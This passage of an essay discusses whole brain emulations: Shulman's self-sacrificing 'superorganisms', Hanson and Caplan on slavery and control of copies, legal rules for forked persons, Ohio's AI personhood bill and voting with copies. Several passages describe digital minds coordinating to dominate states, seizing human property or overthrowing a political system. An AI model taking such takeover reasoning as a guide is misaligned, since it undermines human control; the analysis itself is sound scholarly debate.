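Alexander also describes thousands of copies who pool their retirement savings. When they retire, one is picked at random to live on the pooled savings, thousands of times what she could have saved alone, and the rest disappear. A court today would almost certainly refuse to enforce such a contract against a loser who changed her mind. Under the baseline, either the court enforces it or the group relies on the losers not objecting.

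### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers a family of emulations in which those who lose out do not object. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. Biologists use the same word for colonies of social insects.

Shulman's argument begins with variation in how well people work. Suppose technicians save Ruth's state regularly and find that she drafts contracts best at ten in the morning. Whenever a short task comes in, the family starts a copy from the ten o'clock file and deletes that copy when she finishes, which frees the hardware for the next one. If the task needs background reading, one copy does the reading, the technicians save that copy's state, and later copies start from the new file. He thinks this might multiply productivity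 severalfold for any task that takes less than about an hour. Emulations who cared mainly about themselves would prefer to escape.

This gain might come only once, and Shulman expects larger gains from training. A family could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses, test them, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could experiment on the brain model in the same way. Most changes would probably leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make them more productive. An owner who could not delete the failed copies would soon run out of hardware.

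Saved states also let the family trust new copies. The family can examine one state thoroughly, through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software, and every copy started from that state will begin with the same loyalties. Experience might later change those loyalties, so the members consent to being deleted after a limited time.

Shulman then asks who would volunteer. People who agree with Parfit that psychological continuity matters, rather than identity, may regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Shulman notes that this question covers only an em's descendants, whereas a spur who ends usually leaves only siblings. But he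 doesn't rely on one theory of identity. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects. Even someone who cares only about her own descendants has a reason to make them care about one another, since she wants all of them to do well.

Following Hanson's 1994 model, Shulman expects people to make copies until wages barely cover the cost of running a copy. At that point, a family with even a modest advantage can outbid the others for hardware, and emulations who insist on preserving their own lives can no longer afford to run.

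A superorganism can also protect its investment in training. If every improved copy were free to make more, the copies would soon push their own wages down to subsistence and lose most of the profit. A firm could try to prevent this with patents and copyright, but the incentive to pirate such valuable workers would be enormous. The members of a superorganism refrain from making too many copies, so none of them needs to own the file to prevent its misuse.

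Shulman recognises that a government could ban all this. But if economies double in weeks, a country that permits superorganisms may soon hold most of the world's economic and military power, and other countries would have to drop their bans or accept its influence. He also considers a surprise attack that would destroy the enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 per cent of the attackers. Individuals who value their own lives would face a 90 per cent chance of death, whereas a superorganism could repair the loss by building more hardware. He concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless some form of global government could control the competition.

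### Hanson's reply

Hanson doubts that families need this much devotion. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the same gains cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, though none had agreed to give up their lives for farming. Ems have an advantage over farmers because they can accept the terms of a copy's life before it begins. Under those terms, the copy starts with certain resources, and her life ends when she can no longer pay for it.

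He also points out that loyalty within a family does not stop members of other families from stealing from it or enslaving it. Ems would still need enforceable property rights against outsiders. Once courts and police provide them, applying the same rules within a family costs little extra, and probably less than instilling strongly shared values.

Part of that disadvantage is lost learning. Copies who do different jobs adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. A family that keeps restarting a single version gives up those adaptations, and the copy who is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson also suspects that evolution has already made people about as loyal to their teams as is useful, so more loyalty would reduce something else, such as mental agility. He observes that shared values are stronger within a body or a small team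 than within a nation. He grants that copies of the same intensely trained em will find it easier to coordinate, but he sees no reason for that to extend to much larger groups.

Suppose a family of a thousand Ruths can pay to run only nine hundred next month. Under Hanson's rules, the hundred who have run out of money stop running, as each agreed she would. In a superorganism, the family chooses the hundred it can best spare, and they accept its choice. The hardware bill is the same either way, but under Hanson's rules a Ruth who saved money early can keep running even if she is now the worst lawyer in the family, and a Ruth with an odd speciality can pursue it at her own expense without persuading the others.

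Hanson thus assumes a fixed legal order in which somebody enforces ownership and contracts, and the copies may value whatever they like if they keep their agreements. For Shulman, the copies' shared values replace law within the family. Outside the family, he expects rivalry between countries to erode the law until superorganisms provide enforcement. He imagines two countries that distrust each other policing a treaty with joint teams of copies from each side. The teams would regularly return to a saved state, so that neither side could use what its inspectors had learned in an attack.

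The exchange leaves open how low the cost of enforcement must be. Suppose one spur in a hundred refuses to stop, and each refusal takes ten hours of hardware time for hearings and guards. The average cost of a one-hour task then rises by 10 per cent. Hanson could reasonably call that small, but in Shulman's market, where wages barely cover costs, it may be enough to ruin a family. The result depends on whether lost learning and reduced agility cost a superorganism more than that, and neither man estimates this loss.

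Which arrangement works better probably depends on the length of the job. Hanson's point about learning is strong for careers of decades, in which each copy becomes a different specialist, but weak for an hour's work, in which copies learn little. Yet in his later book he expects short-lived spurs to do most of the work. He also expects employers to favour ems who are comfortable with ending, so his forecast relies on selecting ems for their values as well as on contracts. An economy might plausibly use Shulman's arrangement for spurs and Hanson's for the long-lived ems who make them.

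### Drugged workers

Alexander's main worry about the baseline is what employers could do to ems if few regulations stopped them. He notes that Hanson expects the moral horror of 99 per cent of people to make no difference, because an em economy can copy the 1 per cent who do not mind. Hanson's scenario also allows engineers to tweak minds. Alexander expects employers to keep ems permanently on stimulants, because an em has no body to damage and her employer can restore her from a backup if a dose goes wrong. An employer might also control the reward centre of a worker's brain. Alexander considers this more abject than slavery, because the worker might never want to think about anything except her task.

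Hanson responds in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that he thinks Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human traits are. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, and a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help people do. So Hanson can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive ones in the early em era, though he offers no assurance about the longer term.

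This is a good answer to the prediction that ems will become thoughtless, but a weaker one to the worry about control, because an employer could allow breaks, daydreams and romance and still hold the switch to a worker's reward centre. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, and calls someone a slave if all of their rights belong to another. Alexander's employer could leave the worker her wages and still have great power over her through that switch. Whether he may own it is a legal question that productivity alone does not settle.

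A reader commenting beneath Hanson's reply raises a related problem. A tweak that let an em do the same work with 10 per cent less computing would spread through a whole industry, and its inventors could charge 5 per cent of each user's wages. Ems would then pay outsiders to use part of their own minds. The commenter does not consider what happens to an em who stops paying.

### Slaves

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, objected to more of the book. In his Econlib review (2016), he wrote that its reasoning was not rigorous even if one accepted the technology. According to Hanson's summary in *Caplan Debate Status* (Overcoming Bias), Caplan expects ems to start as slaves because most people, and therefore most legal systems, would not see them as human. Humans would choose, out of self-interest, which brains to copy and under what conditions the copies woke up. In a second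 Econlib post (2016), Caplan predicted that people would treat ems worse than animals and more like characters in a video game.

Saved states make Caplan's argument harsher. In a third Econlib post (2016), he argues that, morality and law aside, employers' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker can do. With ems, they could find out by starting a few dozen copies of Ruth, threatening them with death if they fail to excel, and recording the best performance. They could then threaten every other Ruth with pain if she falls short of it. An owner couldn't do this with a single fork, because the test requires repeated runs from the same starting point. Caplan sees little danger of revolt, since he expects owners to breed ems for docility.

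Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that he never ruled out slavery. He sees no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves, since most people in history were not, even where competition was strong. Threats of pain, he argues, seem to work only for the most routine physical labour. Ems would resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody thinks torturing those people would improve their work in the long run. Caplan conceded that Soviet and Nazi slaves usually produced little, but called the Soviet nuclear scientists a powerful counterexample.

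Hanson also argues that low wages remove most of the profit from owning an em. This is true if many owners compete, as in the 1994 model. But owners would not necessarily free their ems, since an owner can still undercut a free em who insists on wages above upkeep, unless the free em works better because she is free. The argument from low wages therefore also depends on Hanson's claims about motivation.

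Caplan said that at least 90 per cent of the book's details would be wrong if ems were docile slaves. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan reported that 80 per cent of the details there were wrong. Hanson checked the same details and counted 63 per cent, half of which he attributed to Caplan's belief that ems would be literally robot-like. Five pages are a tiny sample, and both men had a stake in the result, but even by Hanson's count, more than half the details on those pages would be wrong if Caplan is right about how ems would live.

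Caplan also doubted that the economy could double every month, since "something as simple as zoning" could prevent it. Hanson answered that earlier eras had obstacles too, and that a city or nation that removed such obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Shulman uses almost the same reasoning to dismiss national bans on superorganisms. If this reasoning is right, Hanson's own legal order is at risk too, because a city might gain just as much by no longer protecting ems who refuse to be slaves.

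Human owners also have less security than the baseline suggests. Ems would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within that human year would be about 40 per cent. Hanson replies that he offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, that ems would hesitate to rob humans if both relied on the same courts and banks.

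Hanson has a better reply about how ems would start out. The first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Volunteers could therefore bargain for good terms. But Ruth can bargain only once, before the scan, and her file may outlast the company that agreed to her terms. To protect her, a court would have to enforce those terms for every instance later started from the file, even by a buyer who promised her nothing.

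## Marriage, contracts and punishment when one person becomes two

Besides bargaining for terms before her scan, Ruth has married, borrowed from a bank and perhaps broken the law by the time she forks. Her husband, the bank and the police all expected to deal with one woman, and now there are two. Most proposals for handling this come from mailing lists, essays, and the invented laws of games and fiction. Nobody has tried them in practice, but several are precise enough to apply to a hypothetical case like Ruth's.

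### Dividing the flat

Tom and Ruth are married, and each owns half of their flat. If they sold it and repaid the mortgage, they would have $100,000. Ruth forks, and the household later breaks up and has to divide the money. The table shows who gets what under four rules, first with two Ruths and then with ten.

| Rule | Tom, with two Ruths | Each of two Ruths | Tom, with ten Ruths | Each of ten Ruths |
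|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original keeps everything | $50,000 | $50,000 for one, nothing for the other | $50,000 | $50,000 for one, nothing for nine |
| Equal shares per head | $33,333 | $33,333 | $9,091 | $9,091 |
| The Ruths divide Ruth's half | $50,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| A contract signed before the fork decides | $50,000, unless he agreed to less | Whatever the contract provides | $50,000, unless he agreed to less | Whatever the contract provides |

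Equal shares per head lets Ruth dilute Tom's share by forking, though it may sound like the fairest rule. With ten Ruths, Tom has lost more than $40,000 without spending or signing anything. If each fork costs $1,000 and Tom does nothing, each new Ruth adds more to the Ruths' combined share than she costs until there are nine of them. Tom can fork in self-defence if he is also an emulation, but not if he has an ordinary human body. Ten Toms and ten Ruths would have $5,000 each, so each side would hold half again, but the couple would have spent $18,000 on forks.

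Each Ruth also ends up poorer, with $9,091 instead of $50,000. Forking to dilute Tom's share benefits Ruth only if she counts the other Ruths' money as her own, or if they have agreed to give it back to her. Tom is therefore most at risk from the kind of close-knit family of copies that Hanson and Shulman expect to prosper.

Tom keeps his half if the Ruths divide only Ruth's half. Sandberg (1997) proposes a similar rule in a mailing-list message, *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*. When you copy yourself, the copies would divide your possessions equitably, unless you had made other arrangements or the copies preferred to pool them.

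But one Ruth can still dilute another's share. Suppose one of the first two never forks again, while the other's branch grows to nine. If all ten share Ruth's half equally, the share of the woman who stopped forking falls from $25,000 to $5,000. A court could prevent this by ruling that each fork divides only the share of the woman who forks. She would then keep her $25,000, and the nine would have about $2,800 each. Some wills work the same way, dividing an estate among branches of the family instead of equally among individual heirs.

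Leaving everything with the original, as Hanson did for simplicity in 1994, also protects Tom. After a fork, though, a court would have to choose between two women with equally good claims to be the original. It could decide by something arbitrary, such as which computer each is running on. A legal column in The Escapist, a magazine about games and popular culture, finds no good reason to prefer an original person to a perfect copy, even when everyone knows which is which. The usual reason for preferring the original is that it did the work of building the life, but the copy remembers doing that work too.

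### An agreement signed at noon

Ruth could settle all this by contract before she forks. DataPacRat proposes such contracts in *Contract and identity law updated for forks*, a discussion on the forum of Eclipse Phase, a role-playing game whose characters can duplicate their minds. Every fork would come with a contract between the two resulting people. If they had not written one, the law would supply standard terms, as it does for couples who marry without a prenuptial agreement. The two would probably own everything jointly at first, and the contract would set out how they could separate.

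Another contributor, Arenamontanus, describes a society that runs entirely on contracts. Before forking, people there sign a statement that divides their possessions evenly or unevenly, or puts them into a company that both forks own. Anyone who forks without one can expect a lawsuit.

Such an agreement is odd as a contract, because Ruth is the only party when she signs it. It binds both women only if the law regards both as continuing the Ruth who signed. If the law treats one of them as a new person, that woman can object that she signed nothing and that nobody can sign away her property before she exists. Enforcing the contract therefore requires a decision about who the two women are. Ruth could partly avoid the difficulty by putting her half of the flat into a trust, since a trust can benefit people who did not sign it.

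Ruth may also write unfair terms. If she thinks she has an equal chance of waking up as either woman, she has a good reason to treat both fairly. But many people would expect to wake up as the original. If Ruth expects this, she may leave everything to the original, and the other woman will remember choosing terms that she now finds outrageous. A court could refuse to enforce an agreement that leaves either woman with less than some minimum, such as a quarter of Ruth's half.

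Tom needs a separate agreement, because nothing Ruth signs alone can reduce his half. Before the wedding, the couple could agree that if one of them forks, the other's share stays the same. They could also agree on what should happen to the marriage.

### Who is married to Tom

A marriage is harder to divide between copies than money is. Carboncopies, an organisation concerned with whole brain emulation, asks, "Who is married to your wife?" It considers whether the marriage belongs to the instance with an unbroken path through space back to the person who married, or whether all the copies are equally married. The first answer may not help with emulations, since an operator could move both instances to new computers at the moment of the fork, leaving neither with an unbroken path.

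If only one Ruth remains married, Tom's situation hardly changes, but the other Ruth loses a husband she remembers kissing goodbye that morning. Somebody also has to choose which Ruth stays married. If they choose by a mark on the hardware, Tom may stay married to the Ruth who wants to leave, even though the other wants to stay with him.

If Tom's wife becomes two people and both remain married to him, he has two wives without having agreed to it, and most countries would have to change their laws on bigamy. Every benefit or duty that the law attaches to a spouse doubles. If she became ten people, a pension fund that owed Tom's widow $10,000 a year would owe $100,000, unless its rules made the ten widows share one pension.

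A fork could instead end the marriage. Many countries already let a spouse divorce without proving fault, so this would give Ruth little new power. But a divorce court settles the money and the children before it ends a marriage, and a fork would end it immediately with neither settled. Ruth might also not have wanted to end her marriage, if she forked only to get some work done.

Sandberg would have those involved renegotiate the marriage. This respects everyone's consent, but the law still needs a rule for the period before they agree. Both marriages could continue for, say, three months and then lapse unless Tom and at least one of the women renewed their vows. If Tom chose one Ruth, the other would be in much the same position as a divorced woman and could reasonably claim the same kinds of support. If all three wanted to stay together, the law would have to allow a marriage of three.

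The couple's children complicate the choice. The column in The Escapist starts from the family courts' test, the best interests of the child. It suggests that having two versions of the same parent might confuse a young child, which favours giving one of them sole custody, and that the spouse would probably follow the children. Older children could divide their time. The confusion may be smaller than the column assumes, since many children already grow up with two mothers or with step-parents. A young child might also suffer more from losing one of two equally familiar mothers than from the confusion.

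In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person* (2012), the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt proposes treating all versions of a person as one legal person unless one of them asks for a separate identity. She is writing about people revived from stored records of their minds, but her rule would also fit Ruth's fork. Tom would stay married to one legal person in two places. A Ruth who wanted a separate identity would bring psychologists to court to certify that she had become different enough, and would then receive something like a birth certificate. Rothblatt compares this to "no fault" divorce and suspects that most versions would never ask for it.

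She argues that people already have conflicting thoughts and feelings, as when somebody is "of two minds", and still have a single identity. But a woman who is of two minds about selling her flat eventually either sells it or keeps it. If two Ruths share one legal identity, one can sell the flat while the other is planning to stay in it. The rule could work for versions who trust each other completely, but others would need limits on what each could sign alone.

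*Should Duplication Be Permitted?* describes a scenario in which both spouses duplicate and "the lot of you can fight over the house". It also discusses a ban on having more than one active copy of anyone, with backups still allowed in case of accidents and a possible exception for copies in different star systems. Such a ban would prevent most of these legal disputes, but it would also prevent the growth that Hanson and Karnofsky forecast.

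### Loans and other promises

Suppose Ruth borrowed $30,000 in her own name before the fork. If only the original owes the debt, the bank risks not being repaid because she could leave all her money with the copy. If each Ruth owes the full amount separately, the bank collects $60,000 on a loan of $30,000. A court could also make each owe $15,000, which would repay the bank the right total, but the bank would lose half if one of them went bankrupt.

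DataPacRat proposes joint responsibility, under which any of the copies can pay as long as the creditor receives the full amount once. Lenders already do this when two people sign for a loan. If one Ruth goes bankrupt, the other owes the whole $30,000 and can try to recover half from her. With ten Ruths, the bank can pursue ten people, so it is safer than before the fork, but each woman risks the other nine defaulting. Joint responsibility also removes the profit from a simple fraud in which Ruth gives one woman the flat and the other the debts.

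For promises other than to pay money, a rough rule is that one instance can discharge a promise to do something, but every instance who could break a promise to refrain from something has to keep it. If Ruth promised to draft a contract for a client by Friday, either Ruth can draft it and the client has no complaint. If she promised to keep the client's secrets, the promise is worthless unless it binds both Ruths, because both know the secrets. Marriage includes both kinds of promise. One Ruth could perhaps pay the household's bills for both, but each would have to be faithful herself.

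In the society that Arenamontanus describes, most contracts contain a "forking clause". A contract for a service such as personal protection passes to one "prime" fork, and the other has a right to an identical contract. Both then pay the monthly fee, which suits an insurer because it gains a customer. An identical contract would not suit Ruth's bank, which would have to lend another $30,000 to a woman with half the assets of the customer it had assessed.

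### Sentences for an earlier crime

With a loan, the creditor should be no worse off and the debtor should pay only once. A prison sentence is harder to divide. In *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, posted to the same mailing list Sandberg wrote on, Lorrey (1997) imagines a killer who makes ten duplicates of himself, pleads guilty and is sentenced to twenty years, with parole after eight. Lorrey calculates that if the duplicates share responsibility and divide the eight years, each serves 9.6 months. If the original does not go into hiding, there are eleven people, so each would serve less than nine months. With 2,920 instances, each would serve one day.

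A rule like this would let a murderer reduce his punishment by copying himself. He would have to share his wealth with his duplicates, as Lorrey observes, and might face lawsuits from the victim's family, but a rich man could accept those losses. Sandberg would punish all the copies for what they did in their shared past. If each serves the full eight years, the killer gains nothing by copying himself, but eleven people serve a total of 88 years for one killing.

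Whether 88 years is too much depends on what the punishment is for. Lee Corbin, in a message quoted in Hanson's *Re: Forks, Duplicates, and Justice* (2001), lists four purposes: deterrence, removal, retribution and rehabilitation. Deterrence requires that nobody can shorten a sentence by forking. Removal keeps a dangerous person away from others, and right after the fork every instance is as dangerous as the man who killed. Each instance would also have to be rehabilitated separately, since reforming one would not reform the other ten. DataPacRat likewise concludes that each fork should serve the whole sentence if the aim is to protect the public or deter crime, but that if the aim is to compensate the victim, it does not matter which fork pays.

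Retribution raises the question of personal identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, it seems right to hold somebody responsible for a past act only if he is the person who did it. Many philosophers also hold that a person cannot branch, so if two people have equal claims to be the killer, neither is. Together, these views let a murderer escape all blame by forking after the crime. If Horace Dent had been a murderer, the judge in Cushing's fable, who ruled that Dent had ceased to exist, would have had to release both duplicates.

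In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, Walker (2020) argues that if a killer could escape punishment by forking, that is a reason to reject theories of identity that forbid branching. He also rejects Lewis's view that several persons shared the life before the fork, and instead distinguishes a type from its tokens. A novel is a type, and each printed volume is a token of it. If a person is like the novel, two instances can both be the person who killed. Walker's argument will not persuade anyone who thinks the law has to adapt to the facts about identity, but it gives a court a good practical reason not to acquit a killer just because he forked.

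Punishing only the original would be nearly as bad. A criminal who knew how the law would identify the original could have a willing duplicate pass as the original and go to prison in his place. Bostrom and Shulman point out that threats of personal punishment do not deter minds that will sacrifice themselves for a group. They suggest that the law might have to act against the group's goals or against whoever created such minds. Even full sentences for every member might deter nobody in a family like Shulman's superorganisms, but a large fine on the family would still hurt its projects.

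### Divorce, demergers and a split ledger

Existing law already divides married couples and companies, and computer users have divided shared records without any law at all.

Divorce is the closest model for the two Ruths' shared life. It can divide a household when neither side is at fault, and courts can keep adjusting the result afterwards. The column in The Escapist proposes "clone alimony", paid by whoever keeps the job until the other finds work that pays as well. Divorce courts also know that their orders do not bind a couple's bank, which can still pursue either of them for a joint loan. But many divorce courts consider what each spouse brought to the marriage and contributed to it, which doesn't help here because the two women's contributions were the same until the fork. The Ruths also never agreed to join, as spouses do, because they began as one person.

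*Copy Rights* (Sandberg, 2001), an entry in the fictional encyclopaedia Orion's Arm, compares copies to a company. In some of its invented jurisdictions, you and your copy form a kind of corporation with equal votes and shared property, which you can split "using standard legal means" if you part. When a real company demerges, its directors draw up a plan that assigns every asset, debt and contract to one of the resulting companies. Ruth's agreement could do the same, which would make it much more complete than a promise to share fairly.

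Demerger law also shows how people abuse such plans. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson used a Texas law on dividing companies to put its talcum powder liabilities into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy within days. American courts dismissed the case only after long litigation. Ruth's creditors would want joint liability to be the rule from the start.

When a company splits, its shareholders often receive shares in both new companies, so they lose little if the plan favours one. This protection does not carry over to the two Ruths if emulations own themselves, because nobody holds shares in both. An unfair plan would then make one woman richer and the other poorer.

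Thousands of computers keep copies of Ethereum, a public ledger that records who owns the coins of a digital currency. In 2016 a thief drained a large investment fund that ran on the ledger. Most of the computers' operators adopted a revised version that returned the money, while a minority continued with the unrevised one, now called Ethereum Classic. The two ledgers shared the same history up to the split, as the two Ruths do, so anyone who had owned a hundred coins now owned a hundred on each.

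Forking doesn't give Ruth a second flat, but it could expose her to the ledger's problem with signatures. Just after the ledger split, a payment that somebody signed on one version could also be valid on the other, so the recipient could repeat it there and collect twice. The two Ruths have the same passwords, signature and answers to the bank's security questions, so either could empty the other's account. They would need new credentials within minutes of the fork, long before any court could divide their property. No judge decided which ledger was the original. The name Ethereum stayed with the version that most people used, and the name Ruth might similarly stay with the woman her employer and friends continued to contact.

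### When the second Ruth comes from a file

All these rules assume that both women remember the wedding, the loan and the noon agreement, but a copy made from an old file may not. Suppose Ruth saved her state in 2040 and married Tom in 2042, and somebody starts a copy from that file in 2045. The copy never made the vow and has never met Tom, but she would be married to him if the law made every copy a spouse. She also did not sign the 2043 loan or help buy the flat. The rules for property, marriage and debt therefore have to depend on when the state was saved, not on when the copy starts.

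Even with that correction, old files cause trouble. The copy may have a fair claim to things that Ruth owned in 2040, some of which Ruth has since sold to people who knew nothing about the file. DataPacRat suggests that anyone who makes a backup should give it joint ownership in advance and specify when somebody may start it. But if every file is a possible co-owner, buyers can never be sure that the seller's title is complete and may refuse to deal with anyone who keeps backups. A safer arrangement would set aside a fixed sum for the copy when Ruth saves the file and give the copy no other claim. In the Eclipse Phase setting, Arenamontanus assumes that a very old backup counts as a possession, "which it might not like". This gives buyers certainty by denying the copy any rights.

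Somebody might also open the file without Ruth's permission. Bostrom and Shulman list involuntary copying, imprisonment and murder among the wrongs that could happen unseen inside a computer, and compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping and human trafficking. If stolen copies shared Ruth's half of the flat, a thief who started a hundred of them would reduce her share from $50,000 to about $495. The copies are victims too and need money to live on, so a better rule would make the thief pay for them. If he can't, the state or an insurer would have to pay, because Ruth has done nothing wrong.

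Many copies would not last long enough to use what they inherited. If Ruth makes eight copies every working day, each for an hour's work, about 2,000 new co-owners of the flat appear and disappear each year. The law could require a copy to run for thirty days before she acquires a share, but an employer who must pay for that share would then have a strong reason to end her on the twenty-ninth day. A share that built up hour by hour would give employers less reason to end a copy on a particular day, though it would require much more bookkeeping.

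Copies may also be too similar for a court to tell apart. The Escapist's column proposes postponing any decision until the original and the copy have developed differently, and suggests that the two might agree on a test of some quality they both value. Rothblatt likewise requires an expert to certify a difference before one version can leave the shared identity. Waiting may help a judge who has to choose a winner, but money is probably better divided early, while the copies still want the same things and neither has a new family to support. In another jurisdiction invented in Sandberg's encyclopaedia entry, rights belong to the whole group of copies, and someone who erases one without permission commits only vandalism. This rule is easier to accept when the copies are a minute old than when they have lived apart for ten years.

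Finally, someone with enough hardware could start a million copies of Ruth from one file overnight. If they divided Ruth's half of the flat equally, each would get five cents. Paying each of them a full widow's pension would bankrupt the fund, and if they shared a prison sentence, each would serve about four minutes. Rules that work at this scale have to fix the total amount of money the copies receive together and the prison time each copy serves.

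### Ohio House Bill 469

A forecaster might prefer to avoid these inventions and assume that present law continues. But some American legislators are now trying to change the law, though with chatbots rather than emulations in mind. Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced House Bill 469 in Ohio on 23 September 2025, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the Ohio legislature's research staff. The bill (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*) would declare all AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them every form of legal personhood. An AI system could not be a spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI system, and any attempt to marry one would be void. It also could not own property, serve as a company's director or bear liability.

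The bill defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces outputs by computational methods. Ruth almost certainly fits this definition. Her lawyer might argue that she is the same natural person who once had a body, but the bill expressly excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person".

If Ohio passed the bill, it would settle nearly every question about the household in the same way. Neither Ruth would be married to Tom, and neither could own any of the $100,000. Assets associated with an AI system would belong "to the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". Ruth's half might therefore go to Tom if he ran her on a computer at home, or to a company if she ran on its servers, however many Ruths there were. Neither Ruth could owe the bank anything or be liable for a crime, and the owner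 or user who directed her would be responsible for any harm she did. This is close to the rule in Hanson's model under which other people own the copies.

Claggett told WVXU (*AI in high schools, in identity theft and in porn among bills*, 2026) that the bill is less about marriage to chatbots than about keeping AI from becoming embedded in financial and legal decisions. Cody Maynard, who sponsors a similar bill in Oklahoma, says in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He wants to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents.

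In *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025), human rights lawyer Heather Alexander and philosopher Jonathan Simon agree that nobody should be able to marry a present-day chatbot, but they object to the breadth of the Ohio bill. They ask whether a patient whose memory depends on an AI-driven brain implant could still marry. A court would probably answer that the implant is the AI system and the patient is still a natural person. It could not give that answer about Ruth, who has no human body apart from the software. Their other objection, which applies to her directly, is that whether a being has feelings is a question of fact, but under this bill no evidence could ever show that an AI system has them.

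The bill has not advanced far. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, on 21 October, 4 November and 13 November 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI and Falcon Forge AI testified in favour, and the technology trade group TechNet testified against. In August 2026, the Ohio House's *Technology and Innovation* page still listed no others. News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* reported that in November 2026 Claggett, who also chairs the committee, said none of its eight AI bills was ready for a vote. The session ends on 31 December 2026, and any bill that has not become law by then dies and must be reintroduced, according to the National Law Review's *Ohio Lame Duck Legislative Update* (2026).

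Even if this bill fails, a forecaster can't assume that present law would treat Ruth as a person. A JURIST commentary (2021) on the television series *Upload* discusses how existing legal doctrine might deny personhood to an uploaded mind as conscious and creative as a living human's. Public Radio Tulsa reports that legislators have passed or proposed bans on AI personhood in Idaho, Utah, Washington, South Carolina and Missouri. Utah's is already law, according to Alexander and Simon. A forecaster who uses present American law as a baseline therefore has to specify a state before working out who owns the flat.

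## Voting when voters can be copied

Voters choose the legislators who write the laws that would decide who owns Ruth's flat. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, some with human bodies and some who are emulations. It holds a referendum on a new tax, which 600 residents favour and 400 oppose. The night before the poll, one of the 400 starts 201 copies of herself. If every instance has a vote, the tax loses by 601 votes to 600, although nobody has changed their mind.

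The copies only need to exist long enough to vote. In Scott Alexander's example, the hardware to run one copy at full speed for a year costs $100. At that price, running 201 copies for an hour while they vote costs a little over $2.

Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" would need changing. The Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, later asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion site, how much of democracy could survive. Its post *Ideas wanted* lists nine features that people claim for democracy. They include legitimacy, equal votes and stability, meaning that powerful groups can take power within the system instead of overthrowing it. Some readers doubted that democracy suited emulations at all. One argued that equal rights make sense for humans because humans are so alike, while emulations could differ far more in their abilities and desires. Others proposed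 voting rules precise enough to try on the town.

### Five rules for the same referendum

All five rules assume that the law lets a copy hold a vote. The table also assumes that the copies run at normal speed and keep agreeing with the woman who made them. There are 600 votes for the tax in every case.

| Rule | Votes against the tax if she makes the copies the night before | Votes against if she made them twenty years earlier |
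|---|---|---|
| One vote per instance | 601 | 601 |
| One vote divided among all copies | 400 | 400 |
| Votes for copies after 18 years | 400 | 601 |
| Votes in proportion to running speed | 601 | 601 |
| Votes for licensed copies only, with none licensed | 400 | 400 |

One vote per instance gives an equal say to every mind that has to live under the result, which is an advantage if the 201 copies stay and pay the tax. But supporters of the tax can make copies too. The opponents then need 201 more copies than the supporters make, so the result depends on how many copies each side can afford. Residents who have human bodies, or who dislike the idea of copying themselves, keep their votes but lose influence with every round of copying. A reader of *Ideas wanted* compares this to one ethnic group outbreeding its neighbours, which people already kill each other over, but a thousand times faster.

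Another reader would keep the total number of votes fixed by having anyone who makes a copy split her voting power with it. If copies begin with their creator's opinions, the result then changes only when somebody changes their mind. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that the creator of duplicates might have to share her vote with them. In the town, the woman and her 201 copies would each have 1/202 of a vote, and the tax would pass by 600 to 400.

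Dividing a person's vote among her copies removes the motive for copying oneself before an election, but it raises the problem of what happens to a copy's share when the copy ends. Suppose Ruth makes eight copies in a day, each for an hour's work, and gives each one half of her remaining vote. If those shares lapse when the copies end, she is left with 1/256 of a vote. To prevent this, the shares would have to return to her, but then she could take back the vote of any copy who came to disagree with her by ending that copy.

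A thief could also use the rule to shift someone's vote. Suppose a woman supports the tax, but he has a file of her saved years ago, when she opposed such taxes. If he starts 99 copies from it, 99% of her vote goes against the tax. With similar files of 102 supporters, he could defeat it. The law could ignore copies that a person never agreed to, but those copies would then have no vote.

When copies must share one vote, those who have grown apart lose the most. If each of the thousand or so families of ems in Hanson's forecast had one vote, and eight billion humans had one each, ems would have about one vote in eight million while doing nearly all the work. A group with so much economic power and so little political influence might well prefer to overthrow the system.

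One reader describes an abuse in which people copy themselves just before an election and merge afterwards. A waiting period would stop this, and children already wait 18 years to vote. But another reader replies that people could design emulations not to diverge, and that competition would favour such designs. An opponent of the tax could also start her 201 copies 18 years before the election. Running them until they could vote would cost about $360,000 at full speed, or about $360 at a thousandth of full speed.

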